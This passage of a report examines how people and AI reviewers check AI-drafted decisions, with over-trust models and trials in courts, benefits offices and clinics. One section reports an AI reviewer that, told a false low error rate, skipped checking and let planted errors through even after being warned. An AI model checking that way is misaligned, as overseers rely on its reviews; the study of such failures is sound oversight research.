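For example, an official might believe that 1% of drafts are wrong when 10% are. The official then checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes, and 8.5% of decisions go out with an error instead of 0.85%. The office's time records show about 12 minutes saved per draft, but once the effects of the extra errors are counted, the office has lost 33.5 minutes per draft. An official who thinks drafts are ten times worse than they are loses only 7 minutes per draft, but a manager who looks only at time records would see the trusting official as more productive.

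These figures depend on the exponential curve, but the effect has the same direction whatever the curve's shape, because an extra minute of checking is worth more when a reviewer expects more errors. Lijo proves from this that over-trust can never lead to longer or more accurate checking.

Qi and Wang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a different model, in which a worker divides limited effort among several projects. A better AI can make their joint results worse if the worker overrates it, while underrating it only slows the improvement.

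### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on language models. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs, each with nine figures on three companies' quarterly results. Lijo put a wrong figure into some of the briefs and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

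When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either all nine figures or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every figure in every review. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three lookups caught 48%.

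Lijo then told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it was told the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Using the time values in the instructions, the AI reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the whole loss came from lines it didn't look up.

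Warning the AI reviewer did not help. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of them, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified but still checked nothing.

The experiment provides little evidence about officials, because the AI reviewer was following a calculation set out in its instructions, and officials aren't given values to calculate with. It also didn't test the central prediction, that a better tool lets through just as many errors, because nine lookups were enough to check every figure. The results are more relevant to agencies that use a second language model to check drafts, because a wrong statement in its instructions about the drafter's accuracy can stop it from checking.

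Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review its drafts corrected nothing and cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Copying figures from company accounts is easier than reading a badly scanned payslip, but some sections of a decision may already be accurate enough that checking them wastes time.

### Six sections instead of one draft

Lijo treats a draft as a single piece. The extension below, to drafts split into sections, was derived for this report and uses invented error rates.

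Suppose a draft has six sections, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all six are right is 0.95^6, or 73.5%, so 26.5% of drafts contain at least one error. If the reviewer catches and corrects 80% of the errors in every section, each section still has a 1% chance of being wrong, and 1 − 0.99^6 = 5.9% of decisions go out with an error.

Some faults lie between sections, for example when the reasons still rely on an income figure that is no longer in the facts. If 2% of drafts have such a fault and nobody notices it, the share of decisions with an error rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99^6 = 7.7%. Even perfect checking within every section would still leave errors in 2% of decisions.

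Other changes to the example make a bigger difference. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was:

| Change | Decisions with an error after review |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| 2% of drafts have a fault between sections that nobody sees | 7.7% |
| One repair in ten leaves a new error in the section | 8.1% |
| The reviewer approves one of the six sections unread | 9.7% |
| The reviewer notices 80% of errors but corrects only 80% of those | 10.3% |

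### What splitting can improve

Splitting a draft into sections helps a reviewer catch errors only if it makes the individual checks easier or helps the reviewer divide the time better. For example, if errors take 5 minutes to find on average in the whole draft and 50 seconds in each of six equal sections, the reviewer needs about eight minutes to catch 80% of them either way.

A check is easier when the reviewer has a narrow question and the right evidence next to it, such as the income figure beside the payslip. Splitting a draft without providing these may achieve little. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 software developers to review about 100 lines of changed code with three planted errors. Half saw two separate changes mixed together, and half saw them one at a time. The developers with the split version found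 17 errors in total and the others found 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups took about 13 or 14 minutes.

The split version did reduce false alarms, from six to one. Lijo's model omits false alarms, but they matter in casework because an official who "corrects" a figure that was right creates an error. With so few developers and only two parts, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in the number of errors found. Still, it gives no reason to expect that splitting alone would produce such an increase.

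Dividing the time better looks more promising. Suppose 20% of drafts have an error in the facts, 6% in the reasons and 1% in each of the other four sections, which keeps the average number of errors per draft the same as before. If a reviewer spreads eight minutes evenly over the sections, 5.9% of decisions still go out wrong. The best plan is to spend about 3 minutes 10 seconds on the facts, 2 minutes 10 seconds on the reasons and 40 seconds on each of the others, which cuts that to 2.6%. This plan follows a rule from search theory, which is to shift time until an error is equally likely to remain in every place searched.

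The plan requires knowing where the errors are. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had doctors check 100 summaries by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The errors were very unevenly spread. The summaries left out relevant physical examination findings in 20% of cases and parts of the patient's account in 10%. Invented details appeared mostly in the plan for further care and in a section for other events.

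Information about where errors are likely goes out of date, though. Inaccuracies in the patient's medical history affected 10% of summaries by the older GPT-3.5 and only 1% of those by GPT-4. An agency would have to measure the errors in its own drafts again whenever it changed the model.

Sections also differ in how hard they are to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool is worth using where checking takes much less time than doing the work, as in copying fields from a form, but not where it takes nearly as long as deciding. If it takes an hour on average to find a flaw in the reasons, q† for that section is 60/590, or about 10%, and a reviewer who follows the formula would let through reasons that were wrong in almost one case in ten. A split draft at least lets the agency treat such a section differently, as JusBuild does by having the judge write the reasons.

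### What splitting can hide

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, tested language models on 2,000 prompts for long stories and found that the models contradicted themselves, most often about facts and the order of events. Stories can run to tens of thousands of words, so a two-page benefit letter should have far fewer contradictions. The 2% in the example is a guess. Software comparisons catch only some contradictions, so someone still has to read the whole finished letter.

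The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong as well. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that small open models were 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to make a false claim after a false one as after a true one, and the effect grew with model size. Stronger models repeat mistakes too. In *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5 reused 5% of its wrong references later in the same conversation, and the version with extended reasoning reused 9%.

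If a single wrong fact caused the errors in all six sections, only 5% of drafts would contain an error instead of 26%, but those drafts would be wrong in every section. Whether the reviewer catches the error depends on what they compare each section with. Six separate comparisons with the case file, each with an 80% chance of success, would catch nearly every wrong fact. But a reviewer who checks the facts against the file, and the later sections only against the facts, has just one chance to catch it, even though the file will record six approvals.

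Omissions can be an argument for or against splitting a draft, and AI reviewers are poor at finding them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain that omissions are hard to find because there is no text to point at. In their tests on clinical notes, eight AI checkers could barely tell a note with a missing fact from a complete one.

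Fox and colleagues got better results by having the AI first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. Their more sensitive method flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. Compulsory template fields work similarly, but they don't help with a relevant fact that nobody thought to give a field, like the second employer's letter in *Kariminezhad*. People may have less trouble with omissions than machines do, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

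Splitting can also encourage approval by habit, even in a reviewer who sensibly weighs the time a check takes against the errors it would catch. Suppose a tool makes an error in 4% of drafts, and the errors are spread evenly over six sections, so each section is wrong about 0.7% of the time. With Lijo's numbers, checking the whole draft is worthwhile, and 0.85% of decisions are issued with an error. But if the reviewer has to search the same file again for every section, so that κ is still 5 minutes each time, no section reaches the 0.85% threshold for checking. A reviewer who decides section by section would approve all six unread, and the full 4% of decisions would be issued with an error. Good citations should keep κ well below 5 minutes per section, but an approval button without the evidence next to it could make review worse.

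### How the other assumptions hold up

Many drafts contain more than one error. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* counted 134 errors in 20 notes that a language model had rewritten, almost seven per note. The 356 AI-drafted notes in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* were much better, with 68% raising no concerns, 18% containing an omission and 11.5% a false statement. When a draft has several errors, splitting it has an advantage that the calculation leaves out, because a reviewer who finds a mistake in the facts section and feels the job is done still has to open the reasons section.

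The exponential curve is doubtful too. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), a paper on software testing, suggests that a review might progress steadily instead, and that a given technique may never find certain errors, however long it runs. When Lijo tried other curves, the logarithmic rule for checking time no longer held, but over-trust did not make the work slower or better in any of 12 comparisons.

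Errors that checking cannot find are the more serious problem. Bartolucci and Vivo include them in their formula as a minimum error rate that more review time cannot lower. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and found that some types of error would stay hidden even if an AI flagged every error it could detect. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases, 24 to 27 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, depending on how well staff corrected the flagged errors, compared with 17 to 21 with flags alone. A reviewer who reads only the flagged sections of a draft loses the chance to find errors the AI missed.

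Repairs are not always sound either, especially when a language model makes them. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, most runs of every model but one had at least one serious failure by the twentieth edit, and the stronger models mainly failed later. Correcting the first wrong fact may not fix the rest of the text. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) replaced the first wrong fact in 111 answers from small models with the right one and let the models continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but it fell about as much when they put in a different wrong fact. This is another reason for reviewers to approve regenerated sections afresh.

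## Trials in which officials and law students checked AI output item by item

Two trials published in 2026 tested how people review AI output in small pieces. In Los Angeles, law students checked debt claims against a list of legal requirements, and some of them saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, which made them faster and more accurate. In Colorado, officials who decide unemployment claims edited questions that a language model had drafted. They liked the tool, but it made no measurable difference to their speed or the average quality of their work.

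### Debt judgments that nobody contests

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, in which the court rules without hearing the other side. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff have to find the faults in a claim themselves. They receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, during which they have to verify more than a dozen requirements.

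This resembles the work of a benefits office more than most court business does, because one side files papers and an official checks them against a list in the statute. But a missed defect here favours the party that filed the papers and harms someone who is usually absent.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts. Three law students independently checked each case, taking 14 minutes on average, and their majority view became the reference answer. By that standard, 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment.

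Four per cent of 188 is only seven or eight cases, so the true share could be from about 2% to 8%. At 30,000 requests a year, that would mean between 600 and 2,400 judgments that the court should not have granted. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a major defect, but the court had rejected none of them on the grounds the audit covered.

### How the Default Assistant works

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. It breaks seven legal requirements into smaller yes-or-no questions, for example whether the complaint states the date of the last payment. Software first converts the filings, about 55 pages per case, into text. For each question, the tool then goes through four steps:

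1. It retrieves the four or ten pages that look most relevant.
2. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the question.
3. A program looks for those passages in the original filings and discards any it cannot find.
4. The model writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages.

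The AI selects quotations before writing, following the method of *Attribute First, then Generate*. The reviewer sees each question with the recommendation, explanation and quotations below it, and can open the page of the filing that each quotation comes from. The reviewer then chooses "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". A requirement fails if any question under it fails.

Some of the tool's answers depend on others, because it first identifies basic facts, such as the account number and the lender that wrote off the debt, and uses them in later steps. A wrong lender could therefore distort several recommendations at once, as the wrong income did in the housing refusal. Worledge and colleagues do not report how often this happened. To test whether the tool works less well for some groups of people, they replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names typical of different ethnic groups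 and of men and women. The tool's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

### The trial with law students

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the Default Assistant. Both groups answered the same list of questions on a website and had the same filings and ten minutes per case. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

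Each student received 12 cases, which would make 792 reviews in all. The published comparison uses 204 reviews in each group, together about half of that total, and Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference.

With the assistant, students' accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The "6.0%" in the paper's abstract is the same gain relative to the starting level. Students also took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement, or about a minute and a half less per case of seven requirements. Assisted students needed a little over four minutes per case, roughly as long as the court's attorneys spend now.

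| Requirement | Accuracy of students alone | Accuracy of students with the assistant | Accuracy of the assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment: the filings prove the date, and the suit came within four years of it | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance: they prove what the debtor owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Address: they prove the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
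| Chain of title: they prove every later sale of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement: a contract or statement shows that the defendant took on the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Declaration: someone who knows the records has sworn to them | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount: the plaintiff asks for no more than it claimed in the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The accuracy gains are statistically significant only for the last payment, the balance and the address. For each of these, a reviewer has to search many pages for a single fact, and the tool puts that fact next to the question. Highlighted passages also saved time in an earlier experiment with law students. The result fits Lijo's model, in which reviewers miss fewer errors when each one takes less time to find. Checking the chain of title takes more reasoning, because the reviewer has to work out whether each sale of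 the debt follows from the one before. For this check, chance could explain both the gain in accuracy and the time saved.

### Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. A reviewer can miss a real defect, or can raise a false alarm by rejecting a requirement that the filings satisfy. The rates in the paper imply these counts:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught by students alone | Caught with the assistant | False alarms by students alone | False alarms with the assistant |
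|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| All | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

The assisted group made 76 fewer errors than the other group, with 68 fewer false alarms and only eight fewer missed defects. In a benefits office, fewer false alarms would mean fewer wrongful refusals. But the court's problem was missed defects, and the evidence that the tool reduces those is much weaker.

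Marking all 1,428 requirements as satisfied without opening a file would have produced 89 errors, two fewer than the assisted students made. Agencies therefore need to count missed defects separately.

Six of the eight extra defects that assisted students caught concerned the amount of money, where they found 17 of 18 defects and unaided students found 11. This gain barely shows in the accuracy figures because assisted students also raised more false alarms about the amount. On addresses, assisted students missed seven of 19 defects and unaided students missed six.

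In each group, eleven reviews involved a case with a major defect that should have stopped the judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of these and assisted students rejected nine, so the evidence that the tool prevents the worst judgments rests on a difference of one rejection. Worledge and colleagues warn against reading much into such small numbers.

The reference answers are uncertain too. The students who prepared them agreed with each other on the last payment date 88% of the time, and the assisted students matched the final answer at the same rate. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of a messy file.

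### When the assistant was wrong

Judging by its accuracy, the assistant got about 100 of its 1,428 recommendations wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these errors. Over-reliance, measured against the unaided students' answers, affected only a few cases per requirement, but it occurred across the requirements even though the assistant quoted its evidence.

If students caught most of the wrong recommendations, roughly 40 or more of their 91 errors must have come from rejecting correct ones, so they were not simply accepting every recommendation. But they added little to the assistant's accuracy. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

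The students used the tool for only a few hours. Staff who see mostly correct recommendations for months might check less carefully, or might learn where the tool tends to go wrong. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court to find out. In August, Stanford University (2026) announced new funding for its work with the court, but no results from a trial with court staff appear to have been published yet.

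### Follow-up questions in Colorado

At the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, officials called adjudicators decide claims for unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Adjudicators often have to ask the worker or the former employer for more detail, for example when their accounts conflict. These exchanges can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own lists of stock questions, which they copy into the case system and adapt.

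Magesh and colleagues worked with the department to build a tool for this step. One model reads the claim and suggests topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects topics or types an instruction, and a second model drafts the questions. Each question appears in its own text box, and the adjudicator can edit, delete or add questions.

Both models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that could run inside the department's secure system. The researchers trained the question-drafting model on 46,000 examples based on the work of the department's most experienced adjudicators. A current model would probably draft better questions, but an adjudicator would still have to read the claim to judge its questions.

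In the trial, eight adjudicators worked on old claims in which the worker had quit. Each handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. The researchers gave each of 200 claims to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This would have produced 800 sets of questions, but one adjudicator was promoted and did not finish, which left 788. Six senior and quality assurance staff then compared pairs of sets for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

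On average, adjudicators with the tool finished a set four seconds faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They completed some easy claims more quickly, but on complicated ones the time spent editing cancelled out the time the tool had saved. The quality raters had no clear preference in 750 comparisons between sets written with and without the tool. With so few adjudicators, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

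The tool lengthened the average set from 3.8 questions to 4.3. Adjudicators asked follow-up questions in 87% of claims with or without the tool, so easier drafting did not lead them to question people when they already had enough information to decide.

### Favourable ratings and a misleading baseline

All eight adjudicators rated the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two said they would use it sometimes. Five rated the draft questions very good or excellent, and four thought the tool saved them time.

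Comparing the tool with the department's past work would have led to the same decision. The quality raters also judged new sets of questions against those that adjudicators had sent when the claims were live:

| New set | Preferred the new set | Preferred the old set |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model alone (90 comparisons) | 54% | 31% |
| Written by trial adjudicators without the tool (105 comparisons) | 56% | 26% |

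The model alone seemed to do better than past practice, although with 90 comparisons this could be chance. The adjudicators in the trial did at least as well without any AI. If the researchers had compared the tool only with old files, they would have credited it with an improvement that people also achieved without it.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for the adjudicators' strong results. The department did not select the adjudicators at random, so they may have been more skilled than average. They also worked without pressure from a backlog and saw the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The data cannot separate these explanations. The researchers expect the tool to help more when an agency has a large backlog and many new staff, which is plausible, but the trial did not test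 those conditions.

The most encouraging result came from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them identify topics they might have missed. When the two worked without the tool, quality raters strongly preferred other adjudicators' questions to theirs, and this gap disappeared when they used it. The researchers suggest that such tools could make casework more consistent, especially by helping less experienced staff. But they selected these two people by their survey answers about the tool, not their level of experience, and two people are too few to support a general claim.

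### What the edits show

The software recorded how much each set changed between the model's draft and the final version. Adjudicators edited the draft in more than three-quarters of cases, used it unchanged in 22% and discarded it almost entirely in 1%. In 202 comparisons, the quality raters clearly preferred sets that an adjudicator had worked on to sets written by the model alone.

Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance. The editing data only weakly support this, because the unchanged 22% could include good drafts and drafts that nobody read closely. An adjudicator who rewrites one question may also overlook a problem with the next. The trial had no planted errors, which would have helped to distinguish good drafts from poorly checked ones. The published figures also describe whole sets, so they do not show whether adjudicators gave each box the same attention.

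### Neither trial tests splitting itself

In Los Angeles, both groups worked through the same itemised list, so the 5.3-point gain measures the effect of adding recommendations with citations to an existing checklist. In Colorado, adjudicators either edited AI questions or wrote their own, and nobody received the same AI questions as one continuous text. The Colorado tool also drafted questions rather than decisions. Deleting one question does not make the next one wrong, so the trial did not test corrections that affect the rest of a decision, such as a corrected income that overturns a refusal.

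The Los Angeles study offers some weak evidence that the checklist itself helps. The court had caught none of the six major defects in the sample of 92 requests, while students using the checklist without AI caught eight of eleven. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may have raised accuracy, since the court does not normally use one like it. But the students also had more time and recent training, and they rejected claims, including sound ones, much more readily than the court did.

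A direct test would give all reviewers the same AI draft, with the same planted errors and source citations, but show it to half of them as continuous text and to the other half in sections. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for an AI-drafted decision. In the Los Angeles study, students caught 75% of defects without the assistant and 84% with it. To detect a difference of that size reliably, the trial would need about 310 defects in each group, compared with 89 in that study.

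### Closer comparisons from other fields

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had students check AI-written solutions to school maths problems and analysed answers from 125 students. Some read each solution as a block of text, while others used buttons to move through it one step at a time. The stepwise group judged 80.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for the block-of-text group, and identified the wrong step 79.3% of the time, compared with 66.1%.

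But the stepwise version also colour-coded the numbers and showed a summary of the problem next to the solution, and either feature could explain the result. Nine out of ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy, error location and speed, which is probably a copying mistake.

Another group saw each solution as a diagram, with arrows from every number to the results that depended on it. This group was the most accurate, at 85.6%, though its lead over the group that saw the stepwise version could be due to chance. A similar diagram might help officials see which sections of a decision depend on a corrected fact.

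Splitting material into parts may slow reviewers down. In the code review experiment by di Biase and colleagues, splitting had no clear effect on the number of errors found, but developers with the split version took a median of 375 seconds to get from the first error to the second, compared with 222 seconds for those with the whole version. The researchers suspect that switching between the two parts caused the delay, but only six developers in each group found a second error, so the difference could be due to chance.

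The clearest test of splitting a text into parts for checking comes from translation. Läubli, Simianer and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Text Presentation on Translator Performance*, gave 20 professional translators German versions of English news articles. Some articles appeared as continuous text and others with each sentence in its own box. When the task was to spot errors within sentences, such as missing words, translators who answered correctly took about two minutes per article with the boxed sentences and two and a half with continuous text. Accuracy was about the same.

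Translators seemed to correct errors that spanned several sentences more often when they saw the whole text than when it was split. The researchers changed a pronoun so that it no longer matched its noun in an earlier sentence. Translators corrected it in 57% to 58% of whole texts and in 38% to 48% of split ones, depending on the page layout. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The whole-text version did better even though the original and the translation scrolled separately, which several translators disliked.

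Translators who regularly used machine translation were the most accurate at finding errors within sentences and the least accurate at correcting names that did not match the rest of the text. Läubli and colleagues suggest that software built around single sentences may have shaped how these translators read. Officials who spend years approving separate sections might likewise come to read each section in isolation.

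The size of the pieces may also matter. *Effects of Translator–Computer Interaction Mode and Educational Levels on Textual Coherence Quality* reports that ten literary translators generally needed fewer keystrokes, and returned to passages less often, when the software divided the text into paragraphs rather than sentences. Most sections of a decision are at least a paragraph long, so splitting a letter into six parts should do less harm than splitting it into sentences.

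Läubli and colleagues recommend letting translators switch between the split and continuous views, as some of the translators they interviewed had suggested. Officials in a benefits office could likewise check the facts section by section and then read the finished letter as the applicant will see it.

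## Experiments on whether reviewers notice errors in machine output

Researchers have measured how many errors reviewers miss, either by planting errors in drafts or by auditing the drafts afterwards. Their results range from five of six doctors removing an invented medical procedure to only five of 20 noticing a missed emergency.

### Four errors in messages to patients

Many clinics let patients write to their doctor through a website, and language models now draft some of the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well doctors review such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics worked through 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI draft that the doctor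 could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts with errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

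At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average a doctor missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An agency therefore can't treat an edit as proof that the reviewer checked the draft.

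Nineteen of the 20 doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use.

The experiment had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some of the doctors in the experiment might have overlooked the blood clot without AI, so the results show missed errors but not how much the doctors over-relied on AI. With 20 doctors and four errors, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

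Doctors in real clinics seem to be choosier. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. A doctor who dislikes a draft can write two sentences instead, but an official can't replace a six-section refusal so quickly and may be more inclined to keep the draft when a deadline is near.

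The outdated vaccination advice is the example closest to casework. A benefit letter that applied last year's rent ceiling would read just as smoothly, and only a reviewer who knew the new ceiling or looked it up would notice the error.

### An invented procedure

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, got much better results with six emergency doctors at a hospital in Seoul. The doctors first wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The team had generated the drafts with Llama 3 8B, further trained on medical texts and the hospital's own cases. Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds per note.

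The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one invented entry, for a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced doctor left it in.

Five out of six is weak evidence for a general rate, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. The doctors also had an unusual advantage, because they had written up the same patients by hand earlier in the session and already knew the cases.

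An official who has interviewed the applicant or worked through the file may spot an invented fact for the same reason. The mention of wiring control circuits would have stood out to anyone who had just read Kémy Adé's application. An official who first learns about the case from the draft has no such knowledge to compare it with.

Reviewers cannot safely rely on memory to check a draft either, because a faulty draft can change what they remember. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that errors in such a report distorted people's memory and view of the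 incident. Two safeguards, one of which was actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

Officials often read a file one day and the draft the next. If they check the draft against what they remember, they may be using a memory that the draft has just altered. They can avoid this by checking the draft against the original document, such as a payslip.

### Wrong advice about the rules

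A draft can also get the law wrong. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong advice affects caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance under SNAP. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations, with about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on topics where government agencies often make mistakes.

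Thirty-one caseworkers answered the questions alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and decided how many would be wrong, from none to 21 out of 45. Since they set the accuracy themselves, the results don't depend much on the age of the models that wrote the suggestions.

Caseworkers who answered alone got 49% of the questions right. Those who saw a chatbot's suggestions averaged 70%. The average was 57% for those who had the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, and 76% for those who had the most accurate, which were right at least 96% of the time.

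For 35 questions, the researchers had both a right suggestion and a convincing wrong one, so they could compare the effects:

| Questions | Caseworkers alone | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

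Wrong suggestions halved the share of right answers, to below the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. The effect was largest on the easy questions, where wrong suggestions cut the number of right answers by three-fifths. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, since the comparison group shows that caseworkers would mostly have got these questions right on their own. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

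The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of suggestions that must be right for the gains to equal the losses. It assumes that people respond to each suggestion in the same way regardless of the chatbot's overall accuracy. Even a poor chatbot helps on hard questions, because caseworkers had little accuracy to lose, but on easy questions a chatbot that is right four times out of five does slightly more harm than good.

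Benefits officials usually know their own programme better than these caseworkers, who have to cover many programmes. Officials will therefore find more of their questions easy, and on easy questions a tool can improve fewer answers and make more of them worse. The chatbot the experiment was modelled on scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions, but only 76% on a sample of them in open form. Newer models probably do better.

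In one respect, the experiment makes wrong advice look more harmful than it would be in an office. The researchers picked the most plausible wrong suggestion they had and asked caseworkers not to use outside help, whereas an official can check the statute. But an official with a backlog may not check it, and the caseworkers showed no sign of slowing down to think when given suggestions. They took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without.

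The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). Gosciak and colleagues conclude that whether people followed a suggestion depended mainly on how inclined they were to agree in general. If officials behave similarly, a tool's effect on a case will depend partly on which official reviews it.

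### A wrong mark with the evidence beside it

People can let an error stand even when the evidence is next to the claim, which is how source citations are supposed to help. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise each, with a provisional mark of 5 out of 10 and, beside it, a list of which of the student's five answers were right.

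For some teachers, the list showed four right answers, so the fair mark was 8. For others, it showed one, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers also varied the source of the provisional mark, telling some teachers that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far they ended up from the fair one on average:

| Provisional mark of 5 | "From a colleague" | "From an AI system" |
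|---|---|---|
| Too low (fair mark 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too high (fair mark 2) | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. The effect was 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers, which is the figure in the paper's abstract, and 14% in the unadjusted averages. When the mark was too high, believing that an AI had given it made no reliable difference.

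The general level of these numbers is more worrying for oversight than the effect of the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. On average, teachers removed only about half of the error when the mark was too low and little more than a third when it was too high, although the list told them which answers were right. Some teachers may dislike giving anyone a 2, and no real student's grade was at stake.

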